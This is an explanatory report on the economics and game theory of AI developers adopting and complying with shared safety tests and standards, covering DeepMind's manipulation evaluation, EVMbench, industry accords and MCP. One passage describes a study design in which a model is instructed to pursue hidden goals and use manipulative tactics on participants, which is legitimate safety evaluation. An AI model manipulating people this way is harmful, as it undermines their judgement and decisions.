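# Why AI developers and governments adopt safety tests and standards offered by leading developers, and whether they comply

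## What is offered, who offers it, and what counts as compliance

Companies that build advanced AI models also build tests for the harm those models could do, and some let competitors and governments use the tests for free. The term "shared safety infrastructure" refers to test suites, evaluation software, written standards, testing services and standards bodies that one or a few developers provide for others to use.

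On 26 March 2026 Google DeepMind released the materials another organisation would need to test a model for harmful manipulation, which means influencing people by tricking them or getting round their judgement. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) presents the release as a way to advance the whole field, and any rival may use the materials. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Each participant rates a belief about public policy, finance or health on a scale from 0 to 100. Some then chat with the model for at least five exchanges while it pursues a hidden goal. The researchers instruct the model to use particular manipulative tactics in some chats and give it only the goal in others. A control group instead reads information cards that also favour one side. Everyone then rates the belief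 again and decides whether to commit to an action, which in one task involves real money. Comparison with the control group shows how far the model moves people, and a count of manipulative tactics in the transcripts shows how often it uses them.

The materials are free, but running the test is not. Google DeepMind needed nine studies and 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India, and it found that results from one country may not hold in another. A rival would have to recruit its own participants, probably in several places. Google DeepMind also has an exploratory threshold for manipulation in its frontier safety framework, a document in which a developer publishes which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A rival whose model crossed a similar threshold would have to delay, weaken or withhold the model. It would lose more by doing so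 than it spent on the test, and free materials would not reduce that loss.

### Four kinds of offer

Software is the easiest thing to share. In February 2026 OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm published EVMbench, which measures how well AI agents find, repair and exploit security flaws in smart contracts, the programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* announced the release of the tasks, tooling and evaluation framework, and The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities* reported that the benchmark contains 120 flaws from 40 audits. Anyone can run such a test and look for errors in it. Within two weeks the security firm OpenZeppelin (2026) reported that at least four of the flaws labelled high severity were not exploitable in practice. Petri, a tool for testing model behaviour, is also offered as software.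 Anthropic has handed its development to the nonprofit Meridian Labs.

A written standard sets out what a developer should test for, how to test for it, or what to do about the results. One example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a frontier safety framework that other developers used as a model. The specifications planned by the Appia Foundation, which OpenAI supports, are more conventional. According to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, they will turn international standards into practical criteria that third parties can use to check a system.

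In a testing service, one organisation tests another's model. OpenAI and Anthropic have tried this on each other's models. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) recorded that in September 2026 Elon Musk proposed that competing laboratories test one another's models before release. A standards body goes further, since it can write and revise rules and decide who may audit whom. The current example is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026).

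These offers differ in how much control the adopter gives up. A company can run downloaded software without telling anyone the result. If it uses a testing service, someone outside the company also knows the result. If it joins a standards body, the rules may later change.

### Who counts as a leading developer

A leading developer is a company whose models, revenue or control of access give it more influence over industry practice than most rivals have. Several companies hold that position in late 2026, though the lists vary. Fladgate wrote of "the four leading AI labs" and named the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Musk's xAI. The White House dealt with three companies, telling Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further, according to Li (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary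 of The Information's reporting. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists six signatories to the voluntary accord on self-policing signed at the White House on 29 September: SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic appear on every list, but none of them can set industry practice alone. One reason is that a technical lead can depend on the task. In the EVMbench results that The Decoder reported, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex exploited the most flaws (72 percent), while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 detected the most (45.6 percent), though this is one narrow test from early 2026. The other reason is political. Companies outside the core group can help to stop a standard, even if they may not be able to write one. Li relates that the White House had drafted an order for a joint public and private regulator, and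 that the plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia publicly opposed it.

A developer can be influential and still perform poorly on safety. Seven experts graded nine developers on safety for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and Meta got a D+. xAI, one of the four leading laboratories on the law firm's list, failed.

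### Public goods, club goods and free riding

In economics, a public good is something nobody can be kept from using, and one person's use of it leaves no less for others. A club good also serves many users without being used up, but its members can shut others out. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, give a stable climate as an example of a public good and satellite networks as an example of a club good.

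EVMbench is close to a public good because OpenAI cannot withdraw the published files, and one laboratory's use of them does not prevent others from using them. It is not fully a public good, because a developer that trains its model on the published tasks makes the scores less informative for everyone. A standards body offers something closer to a club good, since it can reject applicants and its rules work as well for ten members as for five. Testing services fit these categories less well, because the tester can refuse customers and its staff have limited time.

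Free riding means benefiting from a good while leaving its cost to others. Blomquist and colleagues argue that free riding may lead markets to supply too little AI safety, because everyone benefits from a precaution while the company that takes it bears the cost. Their argument is conceptual, and they don't measure the size of the shortfall. A free rider that only uses a rival's published test does little harm, because the test works as well as before, but one that releases its own dangerous model while its rivals hold theirs back removes much of the protection their restraint would have provided.

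### Adoption, compliance and effect

A firm might publicly sign a standard that requires it to delay the release of any model that scores above a certain threshold until it has dealt with the danger. The firm might then run the test, find that its model scores above the threshold, and release it on the planned date anyway.

This firm has adopted the standard. Adoption means publicly accepting a standard or starting to use a test, and the firm did both. It has not complied, because compliance means doing what the standard requires, including delaying or changing a model when a test result calls for it. The standard also had no effect on the release. The firm would still count as a success in a tally of signatories or of tests run.

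Suppose the firm holds the model back for two months, as the standard requires. It has complied, but the standard may not have had an effect, meaning a change in behaviour or risk that would not have happened without it. If the engineers had already decided to wait because the model was full of faults, the standard changed nothing. In *After Hegemony*, the political scientist Keohane drew a related distinction between cooperation and harmony, a situation in which each party's self-interested policy automatically helps the others reach their goals. If a standard were written for a state of harmony, every party would comply with it and it would have no effect. A standard can also have an effect without compliance, as when a firm ignores the required delay but, because of the test, removes the model's most dangerous feature before release.

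*Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 the leaders of both companies pointed to their recent decisions to pause the testing and release of models that fell short of safety standards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had also put off the initial training of its next model by six weeks, according to *AI leaders beg* (Ya Libnan, 2026), a reprint of an Axios article. If these accounts are right, both companies accepted delays to their own models, but the accounts do not establish that a shared standard was the cause. The companies were describing their own conduct while lobbying for regulation, and a run of security incidents that autumn could have led them to the same decisions.

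The White House accord shows that adoption can come months before compliance. The companies signed in September but had hardly anything to comply with for the first three months. According to CNA, they agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. A committee of each company's own board should also meet by that January date to review compliance.

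Developers can also change a standard after adopting it, so any claim about compliance has to specify the version. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if they approached a danger threshold. If a firm rewrites its pledge before releasing a model, the release can comply with the new version even though it would have broken the old one.

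### Two games for two developers

Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can explain why a firm that signed in good faith might still release on schedule. Suppose two developers, A and B, each decide once, without knowing what the other will do. The tables list A's payoff first, and higher numbers are better.

In the costly-standard game, "tests" means running the test and acting on the result. The test itself already exists and is free.

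| | B tests | B does not test |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A does not test** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A gains a point by skipping the test, whether or not B tests. A gets 4 instead of 3 if B tests, and 2 instead of 1 if B does not. The same holds for B, so both skip the test and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would each get if both tested. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Slantchev (2005), in *Public Goods and Institutions*, calls the free-rider problem its collective analogue, which has the same structure but many players.

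A promise alone does not help, because if A and B agree to test, each still does better by breaking the agreement while the other keeps it. A free test does not help enough either. If each developer had to build its own test, and doing so lowered its payoff by half a point, testing would yield 2.5 against a rival that tests and 0.5 against one that does not. Supplying the test raises these payoffs back to 3 and 1, but skipping still yields 4 and 2. A penalty works only if it exceeds the one point that a developer gains by skipping. A penalty of 1.5, for example, reduces the payoffs from skipping to 2.5 and 0.5, so testing becomes the better choice whether or not the rival tests. Somebody then has to detect the breach and impose the penalty.

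People in the industry disagree about whether AI developers actually face these payoffs. According to Fladgate, Zuckerberg has argued that laboratories already have strong natural incentives to move at a safe pace. If an unsafe release harms its maker enough through lawsuits, lost customers or damage to its own systems, the 4 in the table is too high and the dilemma disappears. Amodei takes the other side, and Ya Libnan quotes him as writing that universal compliance requires a legal mandate. The companies' offers so far fit the dilemma better than they fit Zuckerberg's view. The Future of Life Institute noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had each spoken in favour of an option to slow down or pause, but only if other well-funded companies stopped at the same time under verifiable terms. A developer that expects a payoff of 1 for testing when others don't would set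 that condition, but so would one that never meant to stop.

In the coordination game, both developers are willing to test but disagree about which method to use. A prefers method X, perhaps because A's engineers built it, and B prefers method Y.

| | B uses X | B uses Y |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses X** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **A uses Y** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Suppose A and B agree on X. B would have preferred Y, but if B switches alone, it gets 0 instead of 2 because nobody can compare its results with A's. If A switches alone, it gets 0 instead of 3. Neither has a reason to leave, so the agreement holds without inspectors or penalties. An agreement on Y is equally stable.

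The difficulty is settling on the same method. If A and B cannot communicate and each picks at random, with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between the methods, A chooses X 60 percent of the time and B chooses it 40 percent of the time. Their choices then match only 48 percent of the time, and each can expect a payoff of 1.2, which is less than it would get by accepting the other's method. A developer can settle the matter and get the method it prefers by publishing that method first and visibly committing to it, since the other's best reply is then to follow.

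Scholars of international relations have used this pair of games for decades. Snidal (1985), in *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma*, objected to the habit of treating every cooperation problem as a prisoner's dilemma, and Abbott and Snidal, in *International "Standards" and International Governance*, applied the distinction to standards. *Coordination vs. voluntarism and enforcement in sustaining international environmental cooperation* concludes from simple models that states coordinate relatively easily but struggle to enforce agreements to cooperate. The incentives in the two tables do not depend on who the players are, though states differ from companies and environmental treaties differ from AI tests.

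A single safety standard can involve both games. Google DeepMind's rivals might well adopt its 0-to-100 scale and its control group, since they would all gain from comparable results. But agreeing on these would not give any of them a reason to hold back a model that scored badly.

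## Why a leading developer pays for safety work that rivals can use

Google DeepMind paid to develop its manipulation test and then let competitors use the materials for free. If every company preferred to leave such costs to others, nobody would build the test. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained that some groups still get public goods because one member may gain so much from the good that it pays the whole cost itself, even though it cannot stop the others from benefiting.

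### A beneficiary large enough to pay alone

Suppose a test suite costs 10 to build and is worth 100 to the industry because it prevents accidents that would drive away customers and bring harsher regulation. A firm that receives 30 percent of the benefit gets 30 and pays 10, so it builds the suite even if no one helps. If the industry instead had twelve equal firms, each would get about 8.3 from the suite, and a firm that built it alone would lose about 1.7. None of them would build it, although the industry would gain 90.

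A firm gains by building the suite alone if its share of the benefit (F) times the benefit to the whole industry (V) is greater than the cost (C), or equivalently if F is greater than C/V. In the example C/V is 10 percent, so a firm with a 30 percent share gains by building alone, but one of twelve equal firms, with a share of about 8 percent, does not. Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member meets this condition. Even an industry of fifty firms will get its suite if one of them receives 30 percent of the benefit.

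The other firms get 70 without paying anything. Olson called this the exploitation of the great by the small, but said he meant no moral judgement. The abstract of his dictionary entry, *collective action* (2008), calls the result paradoxical.

A lone supplier also tends to spend too little. Suppose a better version of the suite would cost 30 instead of 10 and would be worth 150 to the industry instead of 100. The industry would gain 50 from the extra 20 of spending, but the firm with the 30 percent share would gain only 15, so it builds the basic version. Olson expected small groups to underspend in this way, and to do so more when their largest member has a smaller share.

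Two large beneficiaries can do worse than one. If firms A and B each get 30 from the basic suite, each would build it if it knew the other would not, but each would rather the other paid, because it would then keep 30 instead of 20. Suppose neither knows what the other will do, and each builds with a probability that leaves the other indifferent between building and not building. That probability is two-thirds, since a two-thirds chance of 30 is worth the same as a certain 20. There is then a one in nine chance that nobody builds the suite, and a four in nine chance that both do and one of them wastes its money. States can face the same problem. According to a review of *Why Cooperate?*, the economist Scott Barrett's 2007 book on global public goods, even a good that one country could profitably supply alone tends to be undersupplied without coordination, because leaders would rather have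 another capable country pay.

Olson's condition is hard to check against real cases because nobody can observe a developer's share of the benefit from a safety test. Giving a test away is weak evidence that the condition holds, since the developer may have needed the test itself. Google DeepMind needed a way to measure manipulation for its own frontier safety framework, even if no rival ever did. Once it had the test, publishing the materials probably cost little compared with running the studies. A supplier may also want credit for its generosity, want the industry to adopt the method its own engineers know, or hope that the resulting standard will burden smaller rivals more than larger ones. Because of these private gains, a firm needs a smaller share of the common benefit to justify building a test.

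### Dominant powers and small groups

The economic historian Charles Kindleberger applied similar reasoning to states. He wrote that for the world economy to be stable, "there has to be a stabilizer, one stabilizer" (quoted in Cohen 2008, *A Really Big Question*). He blamed the depth of the Great Depression on the lack of one, since Britain could no longer fill the role and the United States was unwilling to. Scholars of international relations developed the idea into hegemonic stability theory, in which a dominant state, the hegemon, makes cooperation possible by supplying public goods such as open trade. The hegemon corresponds to the firm with the 30 percent share.

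Governments might act this way on AI. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that a great power could set and enforce safety standards mainly to serve its own interests and keep its technological lead, and still protect everyone else. They also warn that great powers acting separately could speed up the race between them and lose some of that benefit.

Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, distinguished two versions of the theory that its supporters had conflated. In the benevolent version, the hegemon pays for the good and smaller states enjoy it, while in the coercive version, the hegemon makes the smaller states pay. Both versions assume that the good is public and that the other states cannot act together. Snidal thought the second assumption would probably fail, and he used simple models to show that a hegemon's decline could lead to a better and fairer outcome for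 everyone. Gowa (1989), in *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups*, replied that the theory's critics had overstated their case.

Among the twelve equal firms, a small group can take the place of a dominant firm. Any two could split the cost of the suite, each paying 5 for a benefit of 8.3. Neither would then withdraw, because the other would not carry on alone and both would lose the suite. A group of three is less stable. Each member would pay only 3.3, but if one withdrew, the other two would still find the suite worth building, and the one that left would get its 8.3 for nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* describes the general difficulty that contributors cannot punish free riders by refusing to supply the good without harming themselves.

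A better suite can also result when the dominant firm loses market share. The firm with a 30 percent share refused to spend an extra 20 on the improved version. Suppose its share falls to 20 percent and two rivals grow to 20 percent each. The improvement is now worth 10 to each of the three, and each pays only 6.7 if they split the extra cost equally. They therefore have a reason to build the improved version together, which would raise the industry's net gain from 90 to 120. But they still have to agree on how to divide the cost, and each will be tempted to let the other two pay.

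A dominant firm that can coerce its rivals can make them share the cost of the suite, or charge them more than the suite costs. Suppose the firm with the 30 percent share also controls something its rivals cannot do without, and makes them contribute 7 of the 10 that the suite costs. The rivals still come out well ahead, since they get 70 in return. But the firm could instead demand 60, spend 10 on the suite and keep the rest, and its rivals would still prefer this to having no suite. A leading developer may therefore be subsidizing a safety standard that everybody accepts, or profiting from it.

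The offers that developers have made fit different explanations. Google DeepMind released its manipulation test on its own, as Olson's large beneficiary would, and OpenAI shared the work on EVMbench with one partner. The Standards Authority for Frontier AI looks more like Snidal's small group, since Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned it together. It could also become coercive if outsiders had to follow its rules to stay in business.

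### The best contribution and the worst

A single contributor can supply the kind of good discussed so far, but many goods work differently. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) classifies goods by how individual contributions combine. Let xᵢ be the contribution of member i and X the amount of the good that everyone gets. Economists had usually assumed that X is the sum of the contributions. Under the best-shot rule X is the largest contribution, and under the weakest-link rule it is the smallest, which Hirshleifer's 1985 correction writes as X = min xᵢ. A chain, for example, is a weakest-link good because it can hold only as much as its weakest link.

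Building a test is close to a best-shot public good. Once one laboratory publishes an excellent suite, four mediocre ones add little, although a second good suite can catch errors in the first. Safe conduct across the industry is often a weakest-link good. If one widely available model will explain how to make a dangerous pathogen, the other models' refusals offer little protection, because anyone who wants the instructions can use that model.

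Suppose one developer's safety effort is 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1 and another's is 0.3. The industry's protection against such a danger is 0.3. If the careful developer builds a better test suite and raises its own effort to 0.95, protection stays at 0.3. Giving the suite to the other developer doesn't change that until the other developer acts on the results. If the other developer then raises its effort to 0.6, protection doubles. The careful developer may even reduce its own effort, since any effort above 0.3 adds nothing to the common protection. It will keep making that extra effort only if it has other reasons to.

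Barrett applied the same distinction to states. His chapter in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) treats the knowledge of how to make a polio vaccine as a best-shot good. A private American foundation, the March of Dimes, funded the research that led to both polio vaccines, and countries everywhere later used them. In Barrett's terms, the benefit to the United States alone exceeded the cost, which meets Olson's condition. Eradicating a disease is a weakest-link good, because one country that fails to eliminate it can reinfect the rest. The World Health Organization was still trying to eradicate polio when Barrett wrote, half a century after the first vaccine.

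Eradicating smallpox depended on the countries that were the weakest link. Rich countries had already eliminated the disease at home, but they had to keep vaccinating as long as it survived anywhere else. Barrett reports that eradication cost about $100 million more than continuing to control smallpox would have, and that it saved the world about $1.35 billion a year. By Barrett's analysis, most countries had good reason to eliminate the disease once the others had done so, but some poor countries lacked the means. The vaccine alone was not enough, because somebody had to pay for its use where the disease remained. International aid paid part of the cost, and the poor countries where smallpox persisted paid about two-thirds. Voluntary donations were meagre, and the campaign nearly failed.

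Safety tests resemble the vaccine in this respect, but a country that eliminated smallpox protected its own people, while a developer that withholds a dangerous model gives up sales and may mainly protect other companies' customers. Barrett's *Why cooperate?* has a separate chapter on mutual restraint, meaning agreements about what states should not do. Withholding a model is more like mutual restraint than vaccination, and treaties on restraint need some means of enforcement.

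The vaccine case also suggests that leading developers may leave gaps in the safety work they supply. Barrett cites an estimate that in 2000 about 10 percent of global research money went to the 90 percent of the disease burden that fell on the world's poorest people. Nobody with the money to develop vaccines for tropical diseases stood to gain enough from them. Leading developers may likewise build free tests for the dangers that threaten their own business and neglect harms in languages or countries where they earn little.

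Hirshleifer found that groups undersupply weakest-link goods less severely than goods that depend on the sum of contributions, and best-shot goods more severely. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested the theory in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*. In their experiments, where participants contributed in turn, free riding was lowest under the weakest-link rule and highest under the best-shot rule. This is because a member of a weakest-link group who cuts its contribution below everyone else's reduces the amount of the good it receives itself, whereas under the best-shot rule it can wait for someone else to succeed.

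That reasoning holds when every member values the good by more than its own contribution costs. A careless developer may not value it that much. If releasing early wins it customers, the sales may be worth more to it than its share of the lost protection, in which case it will stay at 0.3 even when everyone else is at 0.9. Hirshleifer observed that disasters tend to make people unusually unselfish, because the community's survival may then depend on each person doing their duty. A developer that does not believe a disaster is near will not feel this pressure.

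Few real goods follow either rule exactly. Cornes (2007) treats Hirshleifer's two cases as the extremes of a range that also includes "weaker-link" and "better-shot" goods, in which low or high contributions, respectively, count for more than the rest but don't alone decide the outcome. Much of AI safety probably falls between the extremes. The weakest-link rule fits best where one release can harm everybody. When a chatbot gives bad medical advice, however, the harm depends largely on how many people use it, and a careful developer protects its own customers whatever its rivals do.

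### Doubts about the label

Scientists from China and the West who met in Venice in September 2024 called on governments to recognise AI safety as a global public good. Blomquist and colleagues examined this idea in a paper published in March 2025 by an Oxford research centre and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They conclude that it helps explain why states, like companies, will probably do too little about AI safety if they act separately. They propose research questions but do not recommend policies.

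One reason for their caution is that everyone would share the benefits of a safer world, but not necessarily the tools for achieving it. Nobody can be excluded from the benefits of a lower risk of catastrophe. But safety work needs computing power and specialists, and when one laboratory uses them, less is left for others. Patents and trade secrets can stop others from using a technique, and a country may withhold a useful safety tool to preserve an advantage over its competitors.

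Sharing safety work can also spread capabilities. Blomquist and colleagues describe a "safety-capability paradox", in which work that makes models safer also makes them more powerful, or requires powerful models in the first place. Research into how a model works internally, for example, might improve oversight but also help someone build a riskier system. They say developers can separate testing protocols from capability research, but not evaluation frameworks that need sophisticated AI reasoning. Test suites can therefore belong to either group. A developer could use the published EVMbench tasks to train an agent to attack smart contracts.

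A few developers and states create most of the danger and have most of the power to reduce it. The paper warns that describing safety as a good everybody should help to provide could make it easier for them to do less. It might also discourage investment, since a company that expects to give its safety research away may do less of it. Poorer countries may see safety requirements as an obstacle to their development, as they did with limits on emissions. Climate negotiators met that objection with the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which all countries share a duty but some must do more than others.

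Blomquist and colleagues classify safety breakthroughs, such as a new method for proving that software behaves correctly, as best-shot goods. They classify basic safety capabilities and monitoring in every country where developers work as weakest-link goods. They put shared assessment standards in a third class, goods that depend on the combined efforts of many, because developers could otherwise move to places with weaker rules. This class suits a standard in use, which needs wide participation, but not the first draft of a standard, which one company can write alone. Blomquist and colleagues did not test these classifications against evidence from developers.

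### Building, running and acting

One developer can build a test suite for every firm (a best-shot good), but safety also depends on how the least careful firm acts (a weakest-link good). A free suite removes only part of the cost of acting safely. Suppose an adopter would spend 5 to build a suite and 1 to run it, and acting on a bad result would cost it 20 in delay, weaker products or lost sales. If a leading developer supplies the suite for free, the adopter's total falls from 26 to 21.

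Suppose also that the firm gains 3 in reputation if it runs the test and another 8 if it acts on a bad result. The table shows what it gains or loses when the result is bad.

| | Must build its own suite | Gets the suite for free |
|---|---|---|
| **Does not test** | 0 | 0 |
| **Tests and ignores the result** | 3 − 6 = −3 | 3 − 1 = 2 |
| **Tests and acts on the result** | 11 − 26 = −15 | 11 − 21 = −10 |

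The firm tests only if the suite is free. It then runs the test, collects the 3 and ignores the result, because acting on it would bring in 8 and cost 20. The supplier can report one more adopter, but the firm releases the same model on the same day as it would have without the test.

Firms differ in how much they gain by acting on a bad test result. Acting costs 20, so a firm that already has the result will act if it gains more than 20. A firm that must build its own suite needs to gain more than 23, because building and running the test costs 6 and its reputation for testing covers only 3 of that. The free suite therefore changes what a firm does about a bad result only if the firm gains between 20 and 23 from acting. Below 20, the firm tests and ignores the result, and above 23, it would have built a suite and acted anyway. The range is narrow because building is a small part of the total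 cost. It would be wider for a test that was expensive to build and whose results were cheap to act on.

A rule that requires adopters to act on test results may not help, because firms can refuse to adopt it. If the firm in the table must promise in advance to act on whatever the free test finds, it gains 2 from testing and loses 12 if the result is bad, so it will promise only if it thinks the chance of a bad result is below one in six. A binding standard would therefore attract firms that expect to pass, and the firms with the most dangerous models would stay out unless someone made them join.

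A free test makes much more difference when a firm would gladly have dealt with a danger had it known about it. Reputation aside, a model might have a one-in-four chance of a flaw that would cost the firm itself 40, perhaps by destroying its data or exposing it to lawsuits. Fixing the flaw costs 20. Releasing the model untested therefore has an expected cost of 10, while taking the precautions without knowing whether they are needed costs 20. Building and running its own test costs the firm 6, and a one-in-four chance of paying 20 for the fix adds 5, for a total of 11. The firm's cheapest option is to release the model untested.

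With a free suite, the expected cost of testing and fixing falls from 11 to 6, which is less than the 10 the firm expects to lose if it skips the test. The firm therefore runs the test and repairs the model whenever it finds the flaw. Nobody has to inspect or punish the firm, because the repair costs it 20 and saves it 40. If the harm fell on the firm's users and the flaw cost the firm only 8, the firm would not repair it even after the test had found it.

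## Adoption because a common method is useful

A developer may have reason to adopt a rival's test even if it already has a good one, because a score is more useful to customers and regulators when other developers measure the same thing in the same way. Separate tests also cost more. *Standards for global markets* (Büthe and Mattli, 2010) reports that American and European regulators kept using different crash-test dummies even after experts from both sides had helped design a common one in 2004. Makers of cars and air bags therefore had to run two sets of tests.

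A product has a network effect if it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) describes three sources of this effect. A telephone is more useful when its owner can call more people, a computer that sells well attracts more software, and more mechanics can repair a popular car. A widely used safety test could become more useful in all three ways, since developers would have more scores to compare with their own, outsiders would write more add-ons for it, and more engineers would know how to run it.

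### The tipping threshold

Let s be the share of the industry that already uses a standard, on a scale from 0 to 1. A firm gets a value of a from using the standard by itself and a further b·s from other firms' use of it. Switching to the standard costs c. The firm adopts if

a + b·s ≥ c,

which, when b is positive, is the same as s ≥ (c − a)/b.

With a = 1, b = 6 and c = 4, the threshold is 0.5. If 40 percent of the industry uses the standard, adopting it is worth 3.4 and costs 4, so no other firm adopts it. At 60 percent, it is worth 4.6, so every remaining firm has a reason to adopt it. A leading developer that makes up 20 percent of the industry and brings in partners with another 35 percent can therefore get the whole industry to adopt it.

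Firms often have to choose before they know what the others will do. In Katz and Shapiro's model, if customers expect one seller to dominate, that seller can charge more and does come to dominate. The same market could have supported several sellers if customers had expected something different. Expectations can also determine whether firms adopt a standard. In the example, a small firm that adopts first loses 3 if nobody follows and gains 3 if everybody does, so it needs at least an even chance that the others will follow. If every firm puts that chance at 40 percent, none of them adopts the standard, although all would gain if they all did.

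The economists Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner analysed this kind of inertia in 1985. They found that firms can get stuck with a worse standard when they are unsure of one another's preferences, but not when they have the same preferences and full information about one another. A leader can reduce the uncertainty by announcing its partners early, and it can also pay firms to join. With 100 equal firms and the numbers above, the first firm would need a payment of 3 and the fifty-first would need nothing. The payments would total about 77, and the industry would gain about 300 once everyone had joined.

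A leading developer may prefer not to have a common standard. Katz and Shapiro found that firms with large networks or good reputations tend to oppose making their products compatible with others, even when compatibility would benefit society, because it lets smaller rivals take some of their customers. Suppose compatibility would raise a large firm's profit by 1 and a small rival's by 10, before costs, and each would have to spend 3 to achieve it. Together they would gain 5, but the large firm would lose 2 and would veto the plan. If the small firm paid the full cost of 6, both would gain.

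A developer known for caution might have similar doubts about safety tests that produce comparable scores. If its model turned out to be no safer than a newcomer's, a common test would help the newcomer by showing this.

A firm can sometimes make its products compatible with the leader's without the leader's consent. Katz and Shapiro contrast a joint standard, which any participant can block, with an adapter that one firm builds alone. In the 1960s, for example, Honeywell wrote a program that let its computers run software made for IBM machines. An AI developer could likewise write software that converts its test results into a rival's format, if the rival had published the format and the two tests measured the same thing.

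### When other firms' restraint makes cheating pay

A developer can use the same test as everyone else and still release a model that fails it. Doing so becomes more profitable as more rivals hold back their own failed models. Suppose ten developers each have a model that failed the test, and customers would pay 60 in total for such a model. A developer that releases its model can earn 6 if the other nine release theirs too and they all split sales equally, but it can earn the whole 60 if the other nine hold back.

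This makes b negative in the inequality. The firm is also safer when its rivals hold back, but it gets that benefit whether or not it complies, so it does not affect the firm's choice. With a = 1, b = −6 and c = 4, complying is worth 1 to a firm when nobody else complies and −5 when everybody does, against a cost of 4 in both cases, so the leader cannot tip the industry however many partners it recruits. The threshold formula now gives −0.5, which cannot be a share of the industry.

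Some firms may have strong reasons of their own to comply. If a is 7 instead of 1, a firm does better by complying until half the industry complies, and by cheating after that. Suppose this is true of every firm, and the leader signs binding agreements with half the industry. The other half then releases its models, but about half the firms would have complied even without the agreements.

The costly-standard game at the start of the report falls between the two cases. A developer gained one point by skipping the test whatever its rival did, so b is zero, and again there is no threshold. The sign of b for a real safety rule is uncertain. It could become positive if customers came to distrust the few developers that had not complied, because each new complier would then add to the pressure on the rest.

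### Whose method becomes the common one

Firms that all want a common standard may still disagree about which one, as in the coordination game. *The Economics of Networks* describes a similar game for technical standards, which assumes that firms earn less if they disagree than they would under either standard. It says this assumption is common and suits many industries, but that the payoffs depend on the industry. If a developer could earn 2.5 by keeping its own incompatible method, it would reject a rival's method that earned it 2, even if the rival had published first.

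States face the same conflict. Büthe and Mattli cite the political scientist Stephen Krasner, who argued in a 1991 study of global communications that cooperation can make every state better off while giving most of the benefit to the powerful ones. They give their own example of the electrical plug. A common plug would make trade easier and, in some countries, would be safer than the present design. But many countries would have to replace every socket, and each country would rather the others did so.

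If power alone settled such conflicts, American and European companies should do about equally well in international standards bodies, since the two economies have similar resources. Büthe and Mattli tested this by surveying manufacturers in the United States, Germany, Spain, Sweden and Britain in 2001 and 2002, and received 1,385 responses. Of the European firms that answered the question, 93 percent agreed that standards should be developed first and foremost at the international level, compared with 52 percent of the American firms. American firms also reported more often that the first draft of an international standard differed from what they already did.

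Büthe and Mattli's explanation is that European firms learn about new standards earlier. A European country usually has a single national standards body, which passes on news of international proposals and settles on a common position. The United States has hundreds of competing bodies, which share such news only with their paying members.

Early involvement matters because the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart decide the scope of a standard in the early stages. They do not reopen a settled point unless members reject the whole draft. In one survey, 83 percent of European firms typically knew about a forthcoming standard that affected them by the public enquiry, the last stage at which firms could change the content, compared with less than 70 percent of American firms. In the same survey, 79 percent of European firms and 73 percent of American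 firms called early involvement important or very important for influencing the content.

American interests, by contrast, tend to prevail in international accounting standards because American institutions are better organised in that field, according to *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (The Regulatory Review, 2011), Büthe and Mattli's summary of their book. Europe's success with product standards therefore does not come from a general European advantage.

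The survey relies on firms' own accounts of their influence, and firms with more at stake may both get involved earlier and push harder. Joining a committee early is also different from publishing a finished test first, but either can let a firm set the starting point for later negotiations. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would have this advantage in the standards authority they are planning, and a developer that joined later would have to argue against choices they had already made. If the authority worked like ISO, where committees can overrule objections that have no technical justification, that developer would also need expert staff to make its case.

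### The Model Context Protocol

Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024, according to ERP Today's *Anthropic Set to Donate MCP to New Linux Foundation Agentic AI Foundation*. MCP is a set of rules for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data, such as a company's files or a calendar. The owner of a tool writes one program, called a server, and any application that follows the protocol can use the tool.

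A common method saves more work as more applications and tools use it. Connecting six applications to 10,000 tools one pair at a time would take 60,000 connectors. With a common protocol, each application and each tool needs only one piece of software, or 10,006 in all. A seventh application would need one more piece instead of 10,000 more connectors.

Anthropic's rivals adopted the protocol within months. OpenAI announced its support in March 2025 and Google DeepMind in April. Soria Parra (2025), the project's lead maintainer, reported in *MCP joins the Agentic AI Foundation* that by December MCP had 10,000 active servers and more than 97 million monthly downloads of the software kits for building with it. He listed ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot among the products that supported it.

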